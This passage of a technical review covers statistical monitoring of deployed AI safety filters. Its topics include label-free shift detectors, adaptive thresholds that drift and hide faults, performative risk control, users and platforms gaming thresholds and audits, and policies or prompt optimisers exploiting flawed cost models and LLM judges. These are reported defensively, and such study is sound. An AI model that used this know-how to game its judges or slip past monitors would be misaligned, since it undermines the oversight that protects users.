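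But the monitor may withhold everything even when a safe cutoff exists, because it uses a cautious bound, similar to Hoeffding's inequality. Even with a single cutoff, it would need at least 212 outputs with no loss before the bound fell below 10%. An e-process with the highest possible stake could reach that level after 22. Kotte acknowledges that the monitor withholds too much when losses are low.

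The monitor did release outputs in easier conditions. On a task of extracting data into a fixed format, it released 65% of one model's outputs under the 10% limit, with no errors. When Kotte relaxed the limit to 40% for a transfer in which the average loss was 44%, the monitor released 56% of outputs and stayed within the limit.

Like *Conformal Selective Acting*, the monitor needs labels for withheld outputs. A version that learned only from released outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Kotte proves that no such version can guarantee a limit on the observed loss under arbitrary shifts, because the first output it releases might be a complete failure, which would put the average loss at 100%. This argument also applies to a monitor with all the labels, since it must decide whether to release each output before that output is labelled. Its guarantee is possible only because it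 covers expected loss. In practice, labelling withheld outputs helps because the monitor can learn from bad ones without anyone receiving them.

### Detecting a shift without labels

Labels are slow and expensive to get, so operators often monitor something they can see immediately, such as the filter's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample from normal traffic. It computes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of the normal scores but only 50% of the recent ones are below 0.1, the gap is at least 40 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a level that harmless traffic rarely reaches.

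Leong ran the monitor 800 times, with four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. Every run eventually produced an alarm, but in 68 runs it came before the shift, and in 45 the monitor also gave an alarm on a separate harmless stream. Seven runs had both problems. Excluding every run with either problem leaves 694 valid detections, or 86.8%. The average delay ranged from 24 to 94 prompts, depending on the classifier and the shift.

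These were easy shifts, because the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. The monitor also detects changed scores, which are not the same as lost accuracy. It will give an alarm if a filter correctly assigns high scores to a wave of harmful prompts, and it will miss a new attack that gets the same low scores as harmless prompts. (Some changes are invisible to any monitor.)

Smaller shifts were harder to detect. In a simulation, the share of shifted prompts had to reach 20% before the monitor detected the shift in at least 80% of runs. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at a share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts.

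False alarms also depend on how varied the normal traffic is. One classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including code and creative writing. Operators should therefore set the alarm level using traffic as varied as their own.

Leong tested four classifiers that each output a set of possible labels ("harmful", "harmless" or both), which should contain the true label 90% of the time. After an alarm, Leong tried to recalibrate without new labels by giving more weight to old calibration cases that resembled the new prompts. For three of the four classifiers, the weighting had almost no effect. Each prompt was represented by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so the model that estimated the weights could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly and gave every old case the same minimum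 weight.

This failure is easy to miss because a common warning sign of bad weights is a low effective sample size, and equal weights give the highest possible value. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of Llama Guard's sets that contained the true label fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. Compressing each prompt to 32 numbers restored the share to nearly 90% for two classifiers on the jailbreak prompts. But the share can also rise because more sets contain both labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and Leong didn't measure how many did. The calibration cases were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful. No weighting of harmless cases can show how a filter scores harmful ones, so the operator needs new labels.

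### Testing an update on the new mixture

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) combines a label-free alarm with new labels and a held-out check. Small models called probes read a safety classifier's internal activations and estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and raises an alarm if the estimates indicate that errors have become more common.

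After an alarm, the loop works as follows:

1. Record the current mixture of ordinary traffic and new material.
2. Label 300 cases from that mixture and use them to update the probes.
3. Score the updated system on 300 other labelled cases from the same mixture.
4. Accept the update if the system catches nearly as many harmful items as before the shift and blocks few extra harmless ones, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points for each.
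5. Otherwise label 300 more cases and try again, up to four times in total. If every attempt fails, retrain the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on ten categories of harm that were not in the probes' training data. The share of attack items rose slowly from 0 to 30%, and the alarm went off before the end of all 100 runs. The table shows this alarm alongside Leong's, but the delays are not comparable because Leong's shifts were sudden.

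| | Leong | Sandoval and Topcu |
|---|---|---|
| Typical delay | 40 prompts (with a window of 100) | About 7,300 items, when attacks made up 11.5% of traffic |
| False alarms | 2.0% to 9.5% of harmless streams | 15.6% of clean streams (14 of 90) |
| New labels to raise an alarm | None | None |
| New labels to update the system | None | 600 (median), at most 1,500 |

In the slow test, about 420 attack items had arrived by the time of a typical alarm. The classifier alone would have missed roughly 45 to 170 harmful items among them, depending on the category.

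The loop accepted an update in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. With all the labels available, up to 3,720 per episode, the number of episodes with an accepted update rose only to 87. The team retrained the classifier in one of the remaining episodes. After they refitted the probes, four of the five retrained versions passed a new check.

After an accepted update, the new probes caught a larger share of harmful items than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 episodes, and the median change was 1.4 points. In some of the other episodes, performance may have been within the tolerance before the update.

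The check is also weaker than a safety test because it compares observed rates with a tolerance instead of using a confidence bound. With 300 cases, the standard error of the share of harmful items caught was 3 to 7 points. If the standard error was 5 points, an update that truly catches 10 points fewer than before would still fall within the tolerance 16% of the time. The label counts imply that all four attempts in an episode use the same 300 cases, which makes passing by chance more likely.

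An operator could instead run a full safety test at this point, with fresh cases each time. Since the system may need updating indefinitely, the error probabilities of all the tests have to add up to at most δ. Khosravi and Huo's version with restarts meets this limit by giving the j-th test an error probability of 6δ/(π²j²). With δ = 0.05, the first three tests get 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34%. If each test has 1,000 cases, the assistant may give at most 11 harmful responses in the first test, 9 in the second and 8 in the third.

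Even a proper test covers only the mix of requests its cases came from. If attacks become more common afterwards, the harm rate can rise again, as it did when the assistant received more hard requests in June. It is safer to test ordinary requests and attacks separately, then calculate the harm rate for the highest share of attacks the operator expects.

### Mixing in a new policy gradually

An operator who already has a safe policy doesn't need to replace it all at once. Thomas and colleagues considered mixtures of an old and a new policy before release, and an operator can also change the mixture during use. If the new policy handles a random share m of requests, the overall harm rate is

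(1 − m) · h_old + m · h_new

Suppose the old policy's harm rate is at most 1% and the limit is 2%. If the new policy handles 1% of requests, the overall harm rate stays within the limit even if all the new policy's responses are harmful. As evidence accumulates, the operator can rule out high values of the new policy's harm rate, h_new, and give it a larger share of requests. The table uses e-processes with a stake of 0.5 and δ = 0.05.

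| Harm rate of the new policy is at most | Largest share it may handle | Responses needed, if none is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0 |
| 11% | 10% | 56 |
| 3% | 50% | 202 |
| 2% | 100% | 302 |

The operator doesn't need to divide δ among the rows, because with a fixed stake the evidence for a lower harm rate can never exceed the evidence for a higher one. Most of the delay comes at the start, when collecting the first 56 responses at a share of 1% takes about 5,600 requests. The other 246 take about 1,700 more. For an assistant that only writes text, the developers can avoid most of this wait by testing the new policy on held-out prompts first.

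Reviewers have to label every response from the new policy, or a random sample if the operator can wait longer. In a conversation, one policy should handle all the turns, since switching halfway could lead to situations that neither policy would have reached alone. The limit applies only to the average over all requests, so in the first stage, the few users who get the new policy could face a much higher risk than everyone else.

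The calculation depends on the old policy still being safe. If a shift raises its harm rate from 1% to 1.9%, the share of requests that can safely go to the new policy in the worst case falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the rate rises to 3.1%, as the assistant's did in June, giving a small share of requests to a new policy cannot bring the total below 2%, however good the new policy is. The operator therefore has to keep labelling a random sample of the old policy's responses as well.

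## How can an adaptive threshold drift without anyone noticing?

The online rule for the assistant's cutoff relies on reviewers' verdicts. A monitor without verdicts can still adjust its threshold to raise an alarm on a fixed share of cases, such as 5%. This gives reviewers a steady workload, but the alarm rate doesn't show how many cases are harmful.

Suppose 6% of the assistant's drafts are harmful, and the filter always blocks the 5% with the highest scores. Even if it ranks the drafts perfectly, 1% of requests lead to harm. If the share of harmful drafts doubles to 12%, the filter still blocks 5%, and at least 7% of requests lead to harm. The alarm rate stays at its 5% target in both cases. A rule that tracked labelled harm would have lowered the cutoff until the filter blocked at least 10% of drafts.

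The two rules look almost the same:

- Labelled harm: new q = q − η(e − α), where e is 1 after a harmful release and α is the harm limit.
- Alarm rate: new q = q + η(a − α), where a is 1 after an alarm and α is the target alarm rate.

But harmful releases make the first rule stricter, while alarms make the second rule laxer. The sum gives a guarantee about average harm under the first rule, but only about the average number of alarms under the second.

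### Sudden and gradual faults

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) calculates how many extra alarms a fault causes before a monitor of the second kind adapts to it. A fault here is anything unwanted that raises the scores, such as a failing sensor or more dangerous drafts.

Let η = 0.01 and α = 0.05. An alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095 and a case without one lowers it by 0.0005, so each extra alarm leaves the threshold 0.01 higher than it would otherwise have been. Suppose all scores rise by 0.5 and stay there. The monitor behaves as it did before once the threshold has also risen by 0.5, which takes 0.5/0.01 = 50 extra alarms. In general, a lasting score shift of δ (here a difference in scores, not an error probability) causes about δ/η extra alarms, regardless of how long the fault lasts or what the target rate is.

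If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 36 of the 50 extra alarms come in the first 1,000 cases, on top of the usual 50. After a few thousand cases, the alarm rate is back to about 5%, even though the fault is still there.

A gradual fault is harder to notice. If the scores rise by c per case, the threshold can keep up only if the alarm rate settles at

α + c/η

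With c = 0.0001, the alarm rate stays at 6% even after 10,000 cases, when the threshold has moved by about 1.0 (twice as far as in the first example), and after 100,000 cases, when it has moved by about 10. The formula holds until c reaches η(1 − α), or 0.0095 per case, when practically every case raises an alarm. A rise of 1.0 causes about 100 extra alarms whether it is sudden or gradual, but a gradual rise spreads them out.

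With enough data, an operator could detect a rise in the alarm rate from 5% to 6%. Each alarm makes the next one less likely, so the rate fluctuates less than it would if alarms were independent. Over long windows of L cases, its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/L instead of 1/√L. With the settings above, the extra percentage point amounts to three standard deviations after about 2,000 cases. An operator who used the usual formula for independent events would wait for about 4,300. If the scores rose ten times more slowly, the two waits would be about 20,000 and 430,000 cases.

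Drift is easier to see in the threshold itself. Without drift, the threshold's standard deviation would be about 0.05, so a move of 1.0 is unmistakable. Operators should log the threshold along with the alarm rate, although the log can't show whether the drift is harmful.

Atarmla checked the formulas in simulations with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05. For sudden shifts of 0.5 to 3.0, the number of extra alarms matched the prediction exactly in every run. For gradual rises, the alarm rates matched to within a hundredth of a percentage point. In another simulation, the scores rose gradually by 4 or 16 standard deviations while a detector monitored the alarm rate over 400 cases, using the formula for independent events.

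| Extra alarms during the rise | Rises of 4 standard deviations detected | Rises of 16 standard deviations detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points | 3% | 12% |
| 2.5 points | 40% | 97% |
| 3.5 points or more | 100% | 100% |

The speed of the rise mattered much more than its final size. The correct formula also helped. With a window of 800 cases and 1.2 points of extra alarms, a detector using it caught the drift in all 40 runs, while one using the usual formula caught it in none. Neither gave a false alarm in 40 runs without drift.

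These results assume an idealised monitor with a single score, a fault that adds to that score, and random variation that is independent from case to case and has a fixed distribution. The simulations ran the update formula on normally distributed random numbers, so they confirm the algebra but don't show that real failures look like this. Also, a filter whose scores lie between 0 and 1 cannot drift indefinitely.

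### Drift that no detector can single out

An operator who investigated every movement of the threshold would often find nothing wrong. For example, the assistant's scores might rise because users have started to write longer prompts. If the monitor must not raise an alarm for drift like this, it will also miss any fault that changes the scores in the same way. A better detector can't solve this, because the data are the same in both cases.

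Atarmla shows that tolerating drift can hide faults that shift scores up to twice as fast as the tolerated drift. Suppose the monitor has to tolerate harmless drift of up to 0.0001 per case in either direction. If harmless drift lowers the scores by 0.0001 per case while a fault raises them by 0.0002, the scores rise by 0.0001 per case overall, exactly as they would under harmless upward drift. The chance of detecting the fault is then no higher than the permitted false alarm rate, even after a million cases. Anytime-valid tests have the same limitation.

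Atarmla describes every fault up to twice the tolerated speed as invisible, but a fault faster than the tolerated speed stays hidden only if harmless drift happens to offset part of it. Slower faults can stay hidden without any offset. The paper acknowledges that this is a worst-case result and that a detector might do better if such offsets are known to be rare.

The step size η also determines how much drift can go unnoticed. If an operator ignores changes of up to one percentage point in the alarm rate, a monitor with η = 0.01 hides any drift of up to 0.0001 per case. Reducing η to 0.001 lowers this limit to 0.00001 per case, but a harmless lasting shift of 0.5 then causes 500 extra alarms instead of 50.

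### What labels and a fixed reference sample add

Labels avoid the problem because they measure harm directly. If reviewers label a random sample of responses, the labelled harm rate rises only when the drift is harmful, even if harmless drift would move the scores in the same way. But collecting enough labels takes time.

Leong's monitor compared new scores with a fixed reference sample saved from normal traffic. Many anytime-valid monitors instead rank each new score among all the scores so far. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) and *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) both point out that scores from after a shift then enter the comparison and make later ones look normal. This doesn't happen with a fixed sample. After the gradual rise of 1.0, a new score would on average be higher than 76% of the saved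 scores instead of 50%, however slow the rise was.

The saved scores are a sample, so the monitor must allow for sampling error. In a simple version of Liu and colleagues' method, 1,000 saved scores give a margin of 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, so the monitor can't reliably detect a shift that moves the average rank from 50% to 54%. With 10,000 saved scores, the margin is 1.4 points.

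These monitors also take longer to detect shifts that come late. They keep a running score of the evidence that something has changed. The score tends to fall while nothing has changed, so it must recover after a shift. With an earlier method, the typical delay was about nine times as long when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases. Liu and colleagues divide the starting score into many parts, each of which stays fixed until a different starting time. One part starts just after the shift, before it has lost any of its value. In tests on synthetic data and artificially corrupted images, this method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases.

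Comparing scores with a fixed reference sample still shows only that they have changed, so, as Atarmla notes, it suits only cases where every shift counts as a problem. Monitors can also miss harmful shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tested monitors that use a growing comparison pool, and only a small fraction of runs detected a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

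Detection may also come too late. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the velocity readings of four simulated robots. Detectors watched for growing errors in a model's predictions of what each robot would observe next. As the drift got faster, the detection rate went from almost zero to almost 100% over a narrow range of speeds. At one setting, a one-legged robot fell over 25 steps after the drift began, on average, before any detector had reacted. (It also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift.)

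Atarmla treats these results as an example of a monitor adapting to a fault, but Hong's detectors compared the errors with a fixed baseline from before the drift. The results are better evidence that a fixed baseline doesn't guarantee a timely warning.

### When a new cutoff changes the requests

The threshold itself can also cause drift, because people react to it. In June, the operator lowered the assistant's cutoff to 0.6, and 180 of 10,000 requests led to harm. Suppose the stricter filter also refuses many harmless questions, so people who would have sent 2,000 harmless requests go elsewhere. There are still 180 harmful responses, but only 8,000 requests, so the harm rate is 2.25% instead of 1.8%. If the operator lowers the cutoff again, more people may leave.

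The calibration sample was accurate when the developers collected it, but it describes the requests people sent under the old cutoff, and the new cutoff changed what they send. Nobody in this example has tried to get around the filter, though some users might do that as well.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* if they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that it produces:

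θ_stable minimises E[loss(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model on its own data therefore gives the same model again. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

θ_optimal minimises E[loss(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ)

### A stable model can still be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads for one type of coin, and 75% of those tosses come up heads. The optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the true rate to 77%. Its predictions are further from the true rates, but they make the coin more predictable, so the average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188).

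Accurate predictions can also bring about bad outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose 10% of a group default at a low rate and 20% at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate if it predicts a default risk of at least 15%. A prediction of 20% then leads to the high rate and 20% default, while a prediction of 10% leads to the low rate and 10% default. Both predictions are stable and perfectly accurate, but the first leads to twice as many defaults. Retraining cannot move the bank from the first to the second, because each prediction matches the data it produces.

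A threshold that has stopped moving is therefore no evidence that harm is acceptable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, close to the optimal one, if the reaction to the model is weak and the loss is suitably smooth and curved. If the reaction is abrupt, as in the bank example, there may be several stable models or none. In one of their examples, a prediction of at least one half makes the outcome 0 and a lower prediction makes it 1, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

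A model is optimal only for the chosen loss. If that loss measures prediction accuracy, even an optimal model may still have a harm rate above the limit.

### Performative risk control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, give a procedure for loosening a threshold while people react to it. A higher threshold is stricter here, and the procedure starts at one so strict that no loss can occur:

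1. Use the current threshold and collect labelled cases from the people it affects.
2. On these cases, estimate the average loss at each laxer threshold.
3. Add a margin for sampling error and another for people's reaction to the change.
4. Move to the laxest threshold at which the total is within the limit α.
5. Repeat until the next move would be very small.

Step 4 requires that

estimated loss + sampling margin + τ · (old threshold − new threshold) ≤ α

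where τ is not a harm limit but the assumed strength of the reaction. Suppose the limit is 30%, the sampling margin is 4 points and τ is 1.4. The first move can then be at most 0.26/1.4, or about 0.19, even if the estimated loss is zero. The operator has to see how people react to this move before loosening the threshold further.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the procedure uses keeps the average loss within the limit, and the final one is not much stricter than necessary. The main assumption is that τ is at least the true strength of the reaction, which Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge is usually unknown. If τ is too small, the guarantee fails. If it is too large, the procedure takes many small steps or never leaves the safe threshold. The procedure also assumes that the reaction depends only on the current threshold, so it doesn't cover people who learn over time or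 conditions that change for other reasons. The procedure can only loosen the threshold, so an operator needs another rule for tightening it.

The experiments used real credit data with simulated reactions. A model predicted each applicant's risk of serious payment problems, and the system automatically approved those below a cutoff and sent the rest to human review. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if this got them approved. The loss was the share of all applicants who got automatic approval and then had payment problems, with a limit of 30%. (The printed formula for this loss reverses approval and review, but the description is clear.)

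Each step used 2,000 cases, with δ = 0.1. Li, Chen and colleagues measured the strength of the reaction as at most 1.38. With τ at or above that value, the procedure kept the loss within the limit as intended. It also did so at some lower values of τ, where the theory doesn't guarantee it. A second experiment limited the average loss over the worst 10% of cases. This needed 10,000 cases per step and a τ ten times the strength of the reaction, because all of the reaction might fall on those cases.

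The 30% limit was lenient. Half of the applicants in the first experiment had payment problems, so approving everyone would have caused a loss of only 50%. A 2% limit would be much harder to work with. If the procedure divides δ = 0.1 among 100 possible steps, the sampling margin from 2,000 cases is 4.4 points with Hoeffding's inequality, which is more than the limit itself, so no laxer threshold could pass. The normal approximation used in the experiments gives a margin of about one point, which is still half of the limit.

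### The price of performativity

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) calculate how much more data a guarantee requires when a model influences its own data. They study prediction sets, which list the plausible outcomes for each case and should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They aim to reach this probability at a performatively stable model.

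The strength of the feedback is a number L. If two models are a distance d apart, the probability of any event may differ by at most L · d between the data they produce. An estimation error of one unit then changes the data by up to L units, retraining turns this into a further error of L², and so on. The total is

1 + L + L² + … = 1/(1 − L)

To compensate, the original estimate has to be more precise by the same factor, and the data needed grows with the square of the precision. Performativity therefore multiplies the data needed by about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5, 11 for L = 0.7 and 100 for L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no amount of data can guarantee valid and informative prediction sets in every such environment. Mahrous and Di Pietro advise operators in that position to make decisions depend less strongly on the model instead of collecting more data.

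In simulations with L from 0 to 0.7, the amount of data needed was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which fits the predicted pattern. The formula gives about 200 cases for L = 0 and 1,300 for L = 0.7, a sixfold increase. Without the constant term, the increase would be about elevenfold. In a test on credit data with simulated manipulation, prediction sets calibrated on historical data fell well below their 90% target as manipulation increased. Retraining the model and then calibrating it on fresh data kept them close to 90% but made the sets wider.

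An operator would have difficulty measuring L. In the paper's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the density of applicants' scores near the cutoff. If the bank expressed the same scores on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, L would be 100 times smaller, even for the same applicants. The boundary at 1 therefore means little until the operator chooses a scale on which a change in the model and a change in the data are comparable.

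The guarantee also applies only at the stable model, whereas performative risk control covers every threshold used on the way there. This difference matters for a harm limit because the people affected during retraining count as much as those affected later.

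## Who can game an adaptive threshold, and what defences work?

The borrowers and users in the last examples reacted to a threshold without trying to move it for everyone else, but some people have a reason to try. When a threshold adjusts to feedback, whoever supplies the feedback can influence it, such as a group of users with a grudge or a company under audit. Training can unintentionally have a similar effect, because it favours harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

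### A recommender that uses "not interested" flags

Many video apps let users flag a recommendation as unwanted. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses these flags to limit the average share of unwanted videos in people's recommendations. A model scores every video for every user, and the system drops videos that score below a cutoff shared by all users. Conformal risk control sets this cutoff from past flags.

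The system can leave the gaps empty or fill them with videos that the user has already watched and didn't flag. Filling the gaps works only if users don't flag the repeated videos. In data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, users flagged about 0.1% of repeated videos on the second viewing but not the first, which was enough to push unwanted content over the limit. Excluding videos that the user had skipped the first time solved the problem.

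With that exclusion, unwanted content fell by at least the target amount in the tests on Kuaishou data. Ranking quality also fell, sharply when the system left gaps and less when it filled them. It was measured by nDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant videos come first.

Dropping a video can raise the flagged share of the list, just as a stricter filter can raise the harmful share of released responses. The proof for leaving gaps assumes this can't happen, so the method needs the correction for non-monotone losses that the paper mentions.

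Users rarely flagged videos. Even among those who flagged at least one, 60% flagged fewer than one in 1,000. The few who flagged more often disproportionately affected the shared cutoff, so the system filtered more than necessary for everyone else.

### What 40 users can do to the rest

De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, simulated a group that uses the same button to make the recommender worse for other people. The group made up 1% of the users in the calibration data, or about 40 people, and lowered nDCG for the others by up to 20%. (Judging by the paper's formula, this means a drop of 0.20 on the nDCG scale, not a fifth of the original value.)

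The harm guarantee held. False flags make videos look less wanted than they are, so the cutoff becomes stricter and other users see less unwanted content than the limit allows. But their recommendations also become less useful. In the worst case, up to 80% were videos they had already seen.

The effect on the guarantee is easy to calculate. Let α be the limit on the average unwanted share, β the group's share of users, and r the share of its own recommendations that the group flags. Ignoring small-sample corrections, the average for everyone else is then at most

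(α − βr) / (1 − β)

If the average flagging rate is limited to 2%, a group of 1% of users that flags everything uses up half of that limit and leaves about 1% for everyone else. A group of the same size that flags only a tenth of what it sees adds 0.1 percentage points to the average, but its members still flag more often than most users.

The theorem in the paper leaves out the division by 1 − β. This hardly matters for false flags, but it makes the opposite attack easy to miss, in which the group never flags anything. Then r is 0 and the limit for everyone else rises to α/(1 − β). That is 2.02% instead of 2% for a group of 1%, and it would be 2.5% if fake accounts made up a fifth of the calibration data. The paper's claim that coordinated users can only strengthen the guarantee is therefore true only of groups that flag more than the limit.

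The 20% figure is also a worst case, because it assumes the group knows the platform's internal risk scores. When 0.2% of users flagged a tenth of what they saw, nDCG fell by about 10% if they knew these scores and by about 2% if they relied on public like counts.

The group also could not suppress a chosen category of video. Flagging one category reduced its exposure no more than flagging the same number of random videos, because the cutoff depends only on how many videos people flag. However, the simulation recalculated the cutoff without retraining the model that scores the videos. If a platform also trains that model on flags, a group might be able to target a category.

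### One cutoff per user

De Toni and colleagues propose giving each user a separate cutoff based only on that user's flags. False flags then affect only the people who make them. In a simulation of the strongest attack, personal cutoffs raised nDCG for other users by up to 0.3 compared with the shared cutoff, cut repeated videos by about 99%, and kept unwanted content within the limit.

Some of this gain may have nothing to do with the attack. Personal cutoffs also spare people who rarely flag from filtering that suits people who flag a lot, and the comparison doesn't include a system that isn't under attack. Both the attack and the defence have been tested only offline, on recorded data.

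Personal cutoffs also need a lot of data on each person. For a limit of 0.1%, conformal risk control requires at least 999 cases per user. The median user in the 2025 analysis watched about 4,600 videos in a month, so this is realistic for regular users but not for new ones. De Toni and colleagues suggest starting new users with a default, or with the tolerance of their friends or of people who behave similarly. Using friends' tolerances would restore some of the influence that groups lose under personal cutoffs.

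### Companies that choose which version to show

A platform may itself want to look safer than it is. British and European regulators increasingly accept safety scores as evidence that platforms comply with the law. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study an audit in which a detector scores each recommended item for harm and the platform passes if the average score is within a budget. A harmful post may exist in several variants, with different captions, thumbnails or wording. If the detector gives one variant a lower score, the platform can lower its average by showing that variant, without reducing the harm users see.

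Their main example has three harmful posts. The original versions score between 0.85 and 0.95, and the altered versions score between 0.10 and 0.15. With an audit budget of 0.20, the platform could show only the altered versions and still pass.

The repair is to give every variant the highest score that any variant of the same post receives, so that switching between them changes nothing. Every harmful post then scores at least 0.85. If a share H of recommendations is harmful, the average score is at least 0.85 · H, and a platform that passes must have

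H ≤ 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235

With the original scores, a harmful item can score as low as 0.10, so the same calculation gives a bound of 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, or 200%. This bound is meaningless because at most 100% of recommendations can be harmful. The table also includes a milder repair that uses the average score of a post's variants. The last column shows what a platform would do if it maximised its own benefit within the budget.

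| Score given to each variant | Certified maximum of harmful exposure | Actual harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 200% (meaningless) | 100% |
| The average for the post | 42.1% | 14.6% |
| The highest for the post | 23.5% | 7.4% |

Actual exposure is below the certified maximum because harmless posts also use up part of the budget. Burnat and Davidson prove that taking the highest score is the smallest correction that treats all variants alike and never lowers a score.

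They also generated 500 random catalogues of posts. On average, harmful exposure was 100% with the original scores and 11.6% with the repaired ones. All the tests are synthetic. The scores were invented even in an example based on HateCheck, a public collection of hate speech test cases. The random catalogues also gave every harmful post at least one variant with a high score, which the repair requires. The tests therefore illustrate the mathematics but don't show how often a real platform could pass an audit this way.

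The repair doesn't help if the detector gives every variant of a harmful post a low score. For example, if the highest score were 0.05, the bound would be 400%. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such posts separately as uncertified. The repair can also be unfair to harmless posts with many variants, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

Wrong labels weaken the bound further. If the lowest repaired score is 0.90 and each variant's label has up to an 18% chance of being wrong, expected harmful exposure could be as high as 0.20/0.90 + 0.18, or about 40%. The 18% limit has to hold for each variant, because a platform could mostly show the mislabelled ones. Burnat and Davidson propose having at least three reviewers label each variant, but they have not tried this. Three labels are too few to support their example, because even if all three agree with the published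 label, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 63%. It takes 16 agreeing labels to bring that bound below 18%.

### Policies trained against a learned cost

Errors in a learned cost model distort policy training in two ways. In the method that Li and colleagues use, the learned cost determines both the penalty on the policy and the changes to the Lagrange multiplier. If the cost model underrates some kind of harmful response, training does little to discourage it. The underrating also reduces the measured average cost, which lowers the multiplier and weakens the penalty on all other harm.

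This differs from a scorer being biased on a fixed set of responses, because training changes which responses the policy gives and can make the misjudged ones more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, therefore stresses that a learned score must be reliable for the responses that optimisation will favour, not only for those people have already labelled. One defence it describes is to penalise responses with uncertain scores.

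*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports errors of this kind in Safe RLHF's cost model. The model learned from comparisons, so it had to rate one of two harmless responses as more harmful. It also penalised certain terms heavily regardless of context, and its scores sometimes differed greatly from expert judgement. A policy could lower its cost by avoiding those terms while remaining just as harmful. The paper proposes a new cost model and replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty doesn't weaken when the cost model underestimates harm, but the policy still trains on that model's scores.

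Training against a flawed judge can still reduce harm overall. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained policies against Jev, the model whose scores Han distorted. In all 11 runs that used Jev's probabilities as the reward, the amount of harm Jev missed fell. The harm it caught fell faster, so missed harm became a larger share of what remained. With a different reference judge, the pattern held in 10 of the 11 runs. There were signs that training against another, openly available judge had increased the amount of missed harm, and it took two reference judges to distinguish that case from Jev's.

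Even the milder outcome can mislead a safety test. Suppose that before training, 60 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge catches 40 of them. After training, 20 are harmful, and the judge catches 5. The true harm rate has fallen from 6% to 2%, but the judged rate is only 0.5%. If the developers correct it using the judge's old catch rate of two thirds, they get 0.75%, which is still too low because the judge now catches only a quarter of the harmful responses. They need to measure the catch rate again on the trained policy's responses.

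The same thing can happen when a system improves its own prompts without retraining. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave too much weight to certain keywords. An automatic optimiser raised its scores by adding meaningless boilerplate full of those keywords to every explanation. Tuning the judge did not reliably fix the problem. The tuned judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

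### Picking the best of many responses

An operator can also amplify a filter's errors after training. Suppose the assistant writes several drafts, the filter removes those that look unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that the risk can grow with the number of drafts. If 1% of drafts are harmful, pass the filter and earn a higher reward than any safe draft, the reward model will pick one whenever at least one is present. This happens 1% of the time with one draft, 63% with 100 drafts and 99% with 500.

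The real effect was smaller and depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and used another classifier to decide which were truly harmful. With one reward model, the harmful share of the returned responses rose from 9.1% when a single response was generated to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model and the same generated responses and filter, it fell to 6.8%.

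One defence is to limit how strongly the selection can favour any draft. If no draft can become more than twice as likely as it was after filtering, an unsafe share of 1% can rise to at most 2%. Wachi and colleagues tested a method that limits selection in a similar way. With the first reward model, it kept harm closer to its starting level. But with the second, 8.7% of its responses were harmful, compared with 6.8% when the system picked the response with the highest reward. The limit protects against a bad reward model but gives up some of the benefit of a good one, and it can't remove harmful drafts that the filter has already accepted.

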